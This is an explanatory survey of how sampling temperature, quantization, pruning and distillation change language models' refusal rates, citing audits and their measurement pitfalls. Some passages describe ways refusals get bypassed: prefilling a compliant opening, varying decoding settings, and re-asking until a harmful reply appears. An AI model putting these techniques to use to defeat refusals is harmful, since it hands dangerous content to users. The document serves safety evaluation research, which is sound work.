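# How sampling settings, quantization, pruning and distillation change a language model's safety behaviour

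## What changes between the model that is tested and the model that is used?

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb, and they usually test whether a model refuses them before releasing it. The test covers one setup of the model, but people often use another. They may make the replies more random, compress the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) to fit on a laptop, remove parts of the network, or use a smaller model trained to imitate the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model that the developer evaluated, and that a third party often makes the copy with a single command.

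A configuration is a model's weights together with their numerical precision, the sampling settings, the chat template (the fixed markers and instructions that surround a user's message) and the serving software. A build is one concrete version of the weights, such as a particular 4-bit file. Comparisons start from full precision, meaning the 16-bit weights that the developer released or tested. Most controlled comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Researchers can compress and prune these models but not the largest commercial ones, so there is much less evidence on the commercial models.

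### From scores to a reply

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i, pᵢ for its probability and T for the temperature, the formula is

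pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. A small T stretches the gaps between the scores and a large T shrinks them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Next token (score) | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
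|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order (2.5) | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case (1.35) | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification (1.0) | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request (−1.0) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Only the temperature differs between the columns. The probability of the least likely token rises from about 0.1% to almost 8%.

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each new token depends on the tokens already drawn, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the reply. Earlier research that Kaya cites found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and that a model that would otherwise refuse may comply if its reply already begins with "Sure, here is".

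Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Software usually offers it as "temperature 0", which programmers treat as a special case because it would otherwise mean dividing by zero, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. Greedy decoding gives the same reply every time if the weights, the prompt and the numerical details of the computation stay the same. Testers like it for that reason, but chat products commonly sample instead.

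Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the support agent above can only look up the order (now 0.76) or escalate the case (0.24). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the agent keeps three options, because the first two add up to only 0.839, and it can no longer deny the request. Both settings can partly undo the effect of a high temperature, so the temperature alone does not fully describe the sampling.

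The choice of decoding method matters less for ordinary tasks once a model has had chat training. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared 14 decoding methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a set of programming problems, the untuned model solved between 7.8% and 21.2%, depending on the method, and the chat version solved between 16.0% and 21.6%. The chat version put most of its probability on a few tokens, so the decoding method had less effect on which token was chosen. The study measured competence in an older model, so it doesn't establish how decoding methods affect refusals.

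The KV cache also belongs to this stage. For each token in the text, a model computes a key, which is used to judge how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed to those later tokens. The KV cache stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and some serving software saves memory by storing it at lower precision too. This alters the numbers the model computes with, even though the weights stay the same.

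### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores weights, or other numbers, with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a few allowed values. With b bits there are 2^b allowed values. If they are evenly spaced between the smallest and the largest weight in a group, the distance between neighbours is

step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

If a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, 4-bit quantization allows 16 values spaced 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart: −0.30, −0.25, −0.20 and so on. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, a rounding error of 0.02. At 8 bits there are 256 values about 0.003 apart, and the error for the same weight is about 0.0006. At 2 bits the only values are −0.30, −0.05, 0.20 and 0.45, so 0.12 becomes 0.20.

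The error is never more than half a step as long as the weight lies inside the range. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation that each extra bit cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter. The range matters as much as the number of bits. If the group above contained a single weight of 3.0, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.22 and every other weight in the group would be rounded more coarsely. Quantizers therefore split the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. These scales also take up space, so "4-bit" rounding in Kaya's builds uses 4.5 bits per weight in groups of 64 weights and 5 bits in groups of 32. The saving is still large, since Kurt's 16-bit file of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 15 GiB and a 4-bit copy needs little more than a quarter of that.

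Several formats recur in the safety literature. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. Its labels describe how the weights are rounded. In Q4_K_M, the 4 stands for roughly four bits per weight, the K for a newer family of formats that arranges weights in blocks of 256 with smaller blocks inside, and the M for the medium-sized variant. Q2_K belongs to the same family at roughly two bits. These numbers are approximate. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight, while Kaya's Q4_K_M builds of smaller models came to 5.0. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that the designers of these formats never explicitly set out their reasoning, so there is no specification to consult for it.

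AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values more carefully, normally at 4 bits. Both first run a small calibration dataset through the model. *AWQ* (2023), short for activation-aware weight quantization, uses this data to find the weights that matter most to the output, which are those in the channels that carry the strongest signals. It scales these weights up before rounding, which reduces their relative rounding error, and scales the matching inputs down to compensate. GPTQ rounds the weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to offset the error so far. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the mathematics of both methods. *GPTQ* (2022) used calibration text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Web pages contain few examples of an assistant refusing a request, so calibrating on them puts little emphasis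 on preserving the weights that refusals depend on.

FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format. Its values are close together near zero and further apart for large numbers, unlike the evenly spaced values in the example above. Recent data-centre chips calculate with it directly, so it is common on servers, whereas GGUF is used more on laptops.

### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers from a trained model. The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero, on the theory that they contribute least. Deleting scattered weights replaces them with zeros but leaves the network the same shape, so it saves time only on software or chips that can skip the zeros. Deleting whole layers makes the model smaller on any machine but usually does more damage.

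Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher model, which may be texts the teacher wrote or the probabilities it assigned to each token. *UniComp* (2026) evaluates distillation alongside pruning and quantization as one of the main ways to compress a model. Quantized and pruned models keep the original's weights, rounded or with some removed, whereas a student can have a different size, design and training history. The student's refusal behaviour therefore has to come from its own training.

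### How researchers count refusals

In the basic test, researchers send the model a set of harmful requests and record its responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share that it fulfils. AdvBench, an older set of 520 short, blunt instructions, is still commonly used. Other sets contain jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a story, a role or a trick to keep the model from refusing a harmful request.

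A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on such a test, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. They use safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest contains 250 of these prompts. Kaya added 210 harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks to find out whether a build that complied less often had become better at detecting harm or just more likely to refuse unusual prompts.

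A badly compressed model may answer a harmful request with gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor compliance. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, had five linguists sort replies into safe, unsafe, ambiguous and error. For Llama-3.1-8B, errors made up 0.7% of replies at full precision and 6.3% in a 2-bit version. A study that treats every reply except a refusal as compliance will count those errors as harmful.

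Evaluators have to label the replies, and the easiest way is to search for phrases like "I cannot". *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared human labels with those from a detector that used 30 phrases and a 200-character window. The detector found 33% of the refusals. The sample deliberately included 20 replies of two kinds that the detector was known to miss: refusals with a curly apostrophe where the list had a straight one, and refusals that began after a long preamble. Outside those cases, it still found only 60%. WildGuard, a model that other researchers trained to classify replies, found 95%.

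Abbas and colleagues show that a faulty refusal detector can distort a comparison even when it scores both configurations. If it misses the same share of refusals in both, it only makes a real difference look smaller. But if compression changes how the model words its refusals, the detector can report a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose that two builds each refuse 80 of 100 requests, and that the detector catches 90% of the original's refusals but 70% of the compressed build's. It will report 72 refusals and 56, a false drop of 16 points. The error in their own data was smaller. Across eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, a repaired keyword detector measured an average fall in refusals of 4.7 points after 4-bit quantization. Correction with human labels reduced the fall to 3.6 points. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, since some of the replies that no longer refused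 were not harmful.

Many recent studies instead use a judge, a model or person that reads each reply and labels it as refusing or complying. Model judges are much better than keyword lists, but their accuracy varies. Kharinaev and colleagues' judge agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. Kaya's judge agreed on 78%, 81% and 90% of replies for three models. For Qwen2.5-3B, it labelled 21% of replies as harmful, compared with 38% in the human labels. Much of that gap came from replies that the 128-token limit had cut off just as they began to comply. People also disagree about such cases. The two annotators in the study by Abbas and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of two or three percentage points between papers may come from the labelling alone.

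### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, measures capability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts reference text, roughly does too. Refusal is a propensity. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may know all the chemistry it needs. It could write either a refusal or an explanation, and training has made one more likely than the other.

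A good exam score after compression is weak evidence about refusals, because a model can keep its knowledge while becoming more willing to share the harmful parts. Yet evaluation has focused on capability, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes, and people who publish compressed models usually report exam scores and perplexity. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measures capability with MMLU and a science exam, and uses separate tests for refusal and other safety behaviour.

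### Churn and net shift

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful prompts to the original model and to a compressed build. The compressed build complies with eight prompts that the original refused, and refuses seven that the original fulfilled. Each of these 15 changes is a flip. Churn is the share of prompts that flip in either direction, here 15%. The net shift is the change in the compliance rate after opposite flips cancel, here 1 point. A report that gives only the two compliance rates will show almost no change, although 15 prompts got a different outcome.

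Kaya uses the exact McNemar test, as do Abbas and colleagues. It ignores prompts whose label stayed the same and calculates how often a fair coin would split the label changes at least as unevenly. Eight against seven is the most even split possible with 15 changes. Fourteen against one would give the same churn but a net shift of 13 points. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in a thousand, so the shift would be hard to attribute to chance.

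It is normal for many answers to switch between right and wrong (churn) from one version of a model to another, even when the overall score changes little. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared AWQ and GPTQ builds of one model on 1,000 school maths problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong between the two builds and 8.5% went from wrong to right. That was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their baselines, which Singh assembled from public records, the typical churn was still about five times the typical net change in score.

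Similarly, rounding a model's weights to 8 bits can change which harmful requests it refuses without detectably changing how many it refuses. Kaya made 8-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, sent them harmful requests under greedy decoding and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Rounding barely changed how well the models predicted text, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of the replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. The net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Two of the models reproduced their replies exactly when run again with unchanged weights, so the serving software did not cause the differences. With a compliant opening already in place, many replies are close to the line between refusing and complying, and a very small change to the model can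 switch them in either direction.

When Abbas and colleagues rounded Gemma-3-1B to 4 bits, 17.7% of the AdvBench prompts changed outcome (the churn), and the share of replies without a refusal rose by 6.2 percentage points. About 12% of the prompts therefore lost their refusal and about 6% gained one, so the changes only partly cancelled out. The net shift shows whether a build is more compliant overall. Churn matters for judging whether the build will still refuse a particular request that the tested model refused, and how far to trust a test that tries each prompt once.

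Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, ask whether a model that is safe at 16-bit precision with greedy decoding remains safe after somebody quantizes it and samples from it. Developers commonly test safety on only one configuration. The compressed build then inherits the evaluation, as Ferrara (2026) puts it in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, and users of every other configuration assume that the result holds for theirs.

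## Does a higher temperature make a model refuse less?

Suppose that a model has just read a harmful request and that only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming first. One opens a refusal, and the other opens a compliant answer. The refusing token scores 3 points higher, so greedy decoding picks it every time. If the software samples instead, the softmax formula gives the compliant token a probability of

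p = 1 / (1 + e^(3/T))

In this example, the probability that the model opens by complying is about 0.25% at a temperature of 0.5, 4.7% at 1 and 11.9% at 1.5. It approaches 50% as the temperature rises further but never exceeds it, so temperature alone can't make compliance the more likely opening.

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each reply is an independent draw with probability p of starting to comply, the chance that at least one of n replies starts to comply is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

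| Temperature | Compliant start in one reply | At least one compliant start in ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 11.9% | 72% |

At a temperature of 1, the average failure rate for this prompt is 4.7%, but it rises to 38% if a tester counts the prompt as failed when any of ten replies fails. The average describes what an ordinary user is likely to see, while the any-of-ten figure describes what a user can get by asking repeatedly.

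By the same formula, if the compliant token leads by 3 points, greedy decoding always produces a compliant start, and sampling at a temperature of 1 produces a refusing start 4.7% of the time. Suppose the refusing token leads on 90 of 100 prompts and the compliant token leads on the other 10, always by 3 points. The average rate of compliant starts then rises from 10% under greedy decoding to 13.8% at a temperature of 1. With 50 prompts of each kind, the rate stays at 50%, even though two runs at that temperature would disagree on about 9 of the 100 prompts. The net shift therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Real gaps vary from prompt to prompt, and a model can still refuse after a compliant opening, so the example is only a rough guide to real models.

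### One failure in several tries

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that varying the decoding settings exposed failures that tests at default settings had missed. The attack success rate rose from 0% to more than 95% across 11 models, including Llama 2. The 95% figure counts a prompt as a failure if the model complies under any of many settings, so it doesn't measure how often a model complies at any one temperature. It is much closer in kind to the 38% in the example than to the 4.7%.

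Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of figure for the same models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, which proposes a way to preserve a model's greedy refusals at high temperatures. They tested seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts. For each model, they took the prompts it refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten replies to each at a temperature of 2, which is far higher than most applications use. On average, 91.9% of the replies were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and did not refuse. About half of the full prompt set was harmless, so some of the lost refusals were ones the model should not have made.

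If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten tries. The observed shares are well below that. Part of the gap arises because an incoherent reply counts as a lost refusal but not as a coherent non-refusal. The rest is probably because the losses are concentrated in a minority of prompts, and the model refuses the others almost every time.

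### Twenty replies to each of 876 prompts

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in October 2026, has the most detailed measurements at ordinary temperatures. Larsen tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on harmful requests from two standard sets, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, without any added jailbreak text. Each model answered every request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, five times at each temperature with different random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws). A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusing, partly complying or complying.

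Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's replies that get the most common of three labels (refusal, partial answer or full answer). One request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers in 20 replies, so its index is 10/20 = 0.5. The index is 1 when every reply gets the same label, and with three labels it cannot fall below 1/3. Depending on the model, between 18.4% and 27.7% of prompts got more than one label across their 20 replies.

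Those totals mix the effect of changing the temperature with the effect of simply drawing again. Larsen therefore also measured, at each temperature, the share of prompts that received more than one label in five replies:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
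| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

The average flip rate across the models rises from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1, and the mean stability index falls from 0.977 to 0.942. Much of the rise happens by 0.3, and for Qwen 3 nearly all of it does. Even infrequent failures can produce a flip rate of this size. In the example at the start, where each reply has a 4.7% chance of a compliant start, five replies would disagree about 22% of the time. The flip rate also grows with the number of replies per prompt, so it isn't comparable between studies that drew different numbers.

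Although the labels became less stable, the models did not comply more often overall. The compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1. Larsen suggests that sampling at a high temperature may have made some replies too incoherent to help with the harmful request. This is plausible because the software had top-k and top-p switched off, so it could pick even very unlikely tokens. But the judge had no label for incoherent replies, so the published results don't show how much of the drop was due to incoherence. Prasad and Pal also report that labels became much less stable at a temperature of 1 in their more vulnerable models, with up to 53.0% of decisions flipping, even where average attack success changed only modestly.

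Many of the unstable prompts concern copyright. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests had an index below 0.8, the study's cut-off for an unstable prompt, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. When a model has a clear rule about a topic, the probabilities of a refusing and a compliant opening are probably far apart, so temperature has little effect. The overall flip rate therefore can't be taken as the rate for a particular topic such as weapons or self-harm.

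Some flips also reflect disagreements about how much a reply helps. When Larsen merged partial answers with full compliance, the average flip rate over all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging them with refusals instead reduced it to 11.4%. This second merge removes more than half of the flips, but about one prompt in nine still got full compliance in some replies and not in others.

### How far one reply can be trusted

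For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single reply gets the same label as the majority of the five replies at the same temperature. The judge was a larger Llama model.

| Replies per prompt | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

At a temperature of 1, a test with one reply per prompt mislabels about one prompt in ten by this standard. The true error is likely to be somewhat larger, because the tested reply is also one of the five that decide the majority. The majority label also describes a model's typical behaviour better than its worst case. If a model complies in two replies out of five and refuses in three, the majority label is a refusal, but a user who asks twice has a good chance of getting the harmful answer.

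Larsen addresses that risk separately. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, about 13%, at least one of the 20 replies complied. For the median combination among those 454, a user would need two attempts on average to get a compliant reply. The median excludes combinations that never produced a compliant reply, though some of them may occasionally produce one if sampled more than 20 times.

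Even at a temperature of 0, where greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts flipped. Some of these flips happened because the replies themselves differed. Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical replies for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation to tiny differences in the arithmetic when the server processes requests in batches. When two tokens have almost the same score, such a difference can change which one scores higher, and the replies diverge from there.

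The other cause was the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1 and so could label the same text differently each time. Even when all five replies to a prompt were identical, the judge gave them mixed labels for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at a temperature of 0 therefore came from the judge. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81, but this extrapolates from a small group of prompts that may not be typical. Larsen could not run this check for Gemma 3 or Qwen 3. Testers who want to measure a model's own variation need to fix the judge's settings too.

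### The effect on the average depends on the model

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions with no safety content. They repeated each training run five times with different seeds so they could compare the effect of temperature with the effect of chance in training.

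For the Llama-based models, the average share of unsafe requests fulfilled was always higher at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, an increase that Fraser and colleagues call small but consistent. They saw no discernible effect for the Mistral-based models. Even for Llama, the ranges over the five training runs overlapped heavily, so a researcher who had trained only one model might have found the opposite. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on the same data in the same way fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests at 0.7, depending on the seed.

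It is a little surprising that compliance increases in a model that already fulfils most unsafe requests. If its refusals and compliant answers were equally easy to flip, more randomness would turn more compliant answers into refusals than the reverse, because there are more of them. The opposite can happen if the model only narrowly favours refusing when it refuses but strongly favours complying when it complies. Fraser and colleagues did not publish the token scores needed to test this.

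Their sampling at 0.7 was also fairly cautious because they used min-p sampling with p = 0.1, which removes every token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token. In the example at the start, the compliant token is only 1.4% as likely as the refusing token at a temperature of 0.7, so this filter would remove it and the model would always start with a refusal. Larsen's tests used the same temperature with no filter, which is one reason to expect different results from the two studies.

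### Benchmark accuracy over the same range

Refusal is unusually sensitive to temperature only if it changes more than performance on other tasks does. Average performance on ordinary tasks usually changes little between temperatures of 0 and 1, and it does not always fall. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports accuracy of 31.4%, 32.1%, 32.1% and 29.5% on mathematical problems at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

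 The best and worst of these differ by only four correct answers out of 156, which chance could easily produce.

Larger samples show the same pattern. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents at the same four temperatures. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, the median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, though it was 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 7.9 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. A temperature of 0 gave the best accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) reports no significant difference in Gemini 3 Pro's results on a mental imagery test between temperatures of 0.1, 0.55 and 1.

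Some models are more sensitive to temperature than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models on engineering problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. When the other models answered without reasoning first, they got worse as the temperature rose, and one lost 12 points.

 

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer can do better with some randomness. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a 2-bit version of Qwen3-32B rose from 60.6% under greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) to 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6, while the share of replies that got stuck repeating themselves fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. A safety test of a model like this at a temperature of 0 uses a setting that users have good reason to avoid.

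In capability tests too, a stable average can hide large changes on individual test sets. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) compares a temperature of 0 with a higher one for three commercial models on six kinds of puzzle, each with an easy and a hard set. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at the two temperatures differed by 27.1 points on one set and by 13.5 points in the opposite direction on another. Averaged over the twelve sets, each model's accuracy differed by less than 2 points.

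None of these studies measured refusals and accuracy on the same models, so the two can be compared only roughly. The results give no sign that a model's average refusal rate changes much more than its accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. Variation in refusals can still matter more, because a persistent user may need only one harmful answer in twenty tries, while one wrong answer in twenty lowers an exam score by 5 percentage points.

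### Which frontier models still accept a temperature

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose its temperature, but developers of the leading commercial models have largely withdrawn that choice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells programmers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says that, for this earlier model, temperature must be 1 or unset and top-p must be at least 0.99.

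According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, programmers must remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". Users can therefore set a temperature for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which don't offer the "none" option.

Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k in its Gemini API on July 21, 2026. For two models released that day, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the API ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. An evaluator's script that sets the temperature to 0 will therefore run without an error but return replies generated at Google's own setting. The evaluator may then wrongly record the results as greedy decoding, and so send each prompt only once.

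## Do quantized models refuse less?

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits usually leaves its refusal rate roughly unchanged, while rounding them to 2 bits often does serious damage. Researchers disagree mostly about 4 bits, the usual precision on laptops and phones. Some found no loss of safety at 4 bits, and others found drops of up to 16% in a model's safety score. Differences in their rounding methods, prompts and definitions of safety explain at least part of the disagreement.

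### An early audit of 13-billion-parameter models

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad audit in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, another chat model, and scored them from 0 to 100 on eight topics, including toxicity, privacy, stereotypes, fairness and ethics. At 8 bits, no score fell by 3 points or more.

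The main tests at lower precisions used the Llama 2 chat model, with each build made three times using different calibration text. At 4 bits, no score fell by more than 5 points and some rose. The ethics score, which depends on recognising immoral actions, rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and to 76.3 with GPTQ. The other two models showed similar gains at 4 bits.

Hong and colleagues asked questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "agree" or "disagree", and counted any other reply as a refusal. By this measure, the 4-bit GPTQ build refused far fewer of the ethics questions than the full-precision model did. It also mistook fewer immoral actions for acceptable ones when a question included a misleading sentence. Answering more questions is an improvement on a test of moral judgement, but it could look like a loss of safety if the prompts were requests for bomb-making instructions. None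 of the study's eight topics directly measures refusal of such requests.

The 3-bit results were much worse, especially with GPTQ. Its score for avoiding toxic output fell by about 50 points and its score for handling inputs unlike its training data fell by about 30, while its MMLU score fell by only about 8. The 3-bit GPTQ build responded to about 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10% to 60% for builds at higher precision, even though it was instructed not to write anything toxic. It was also bad at following other instructions, and Hong and colleagues suspect that this general weakness caused both failures. AWQ lost less at 3 bits, and its largest drop was about 10 points, on the fairness score.

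The calibration text also affected the results. With GPTQ, some scores varied between calibration samples by more than 5 points at 4 bits and by as much as 15 at 3 bits. Testing a single build therefore gives weak evidence about a quantization method, but most later audits tested only one build of each kind.

### Nine models at three precisions

Prasad and Pal measured how often quantized models comply with harmful prompts. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. They ran each version at six temperatures from 0 to 1, which gave 161 configurations with about 2,000 replies each. A panel of six judge models labelled the replies.

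For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build complied no more often than the original. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest defences at full precision. Its compliance rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%, so at least a fifth of its previously safe replies must have become unsafe. With about 2,000 replies per configuration, a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

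Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety. If 4-bit rounding weakened refusals in general, most of their nine models should have become more compliant. Most did not, which counts against that idea. The result is not good evidence that rounding makes models safer, because if each model were equally likely to move in either direction, seven or more of the nine would still move towards safety about 9% of the time.

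On many of the prompts it refused, SmolLM3-3B may have been only slightly more likely to refuse than to comply, so that a small change to its weights was enough to overturn the refusal. If so, the compliance rate at full precision would be a useful warning sign, but results from one model can't establish that. The study changed the rounding method along with the number of bits, so its 4-bit results apply to AWQ, not GPTQ.

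### Do quantization and temperature compound?

A user who downloads a 4-bit build may also sample from it at a temperature of 1. Prasad and Pal wanted to know whether the two changes together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose that a model has these compliance rates:

| Precision | Greedy decoding | Temperature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 10% | 13% |
| 4 bits | 14% | 17% if the effects simply add |

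From a baseline of 10%, quantization alone adds 4 points and temperature alone adds 3, so the expected rate for both is 17% if the effects add. If the measured rate is 20%, the effects are super-additive (3 points above the expected rate). If it is 16%, they are sub-additive (1 point below). Effects can be sub-additive when both changes break the same refusals, since each broken refusal counts only once.

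Prasad and Pal's measure of this interaction, the Compound Degradation Index, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. It was mostly negative, meaning that the combined effect was usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If the index is read as a difference in compliance rate, as in the example, the combined effect ranged from 19.5 percentage points below that sum to 4.5 points above it. Adding separately measured effects would therefore usually overestimate the combined harm, at least for models like these nine.

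A combination with a negative index can still be unsafe. SmolLM3-3B complied with far more harmful prompts after quantization, regardless of any further effect from temperature. The index also measures only average compliance, so testers can't use it to predict how often the quantized model will change its answer when asked again.

### Other 4-bit audits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes results that fit Prasad and Pal's conclusion. It reports the shares of safe, unsafe and invalid replies to the English prompts in MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages:

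| Model and build | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, full precision | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B, AWQ | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-7B, GPTQ | 93.4% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-7B, FP8 | 92.4% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-7B, SmoothQuant | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full precision | 83.3% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ | 80.6% | 17.5% | 1.6% |

Apart from SmoothQuant, none of these builds differs from its original by more than one standard deviation in its share of safe or unsafe replies. SmoothQuant rounds the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) as well as the weights, and here the resulting build could hardly give a valid reply. Its share of unsafe replies fell from 6.9% to zero, so this broken build would rank as the safest in a study that reported only unsafe replies.

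*UniComp* found a very different ranking from the Gemma results, in which SmoothQuant severely damaged the model and GPTQ had no visible effect. It tested 4-bit AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ and 8-bit SmoothQuant on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and expressed each quantized model's safety score as a percentage of the original model's. SmoothQuant did best, keeping 101.9% for Llama and 96.3% for Qwen. AWQ kept 98.0% and 93.1%, and GPTQ did worst, keeping 84.4% and 86.8%.

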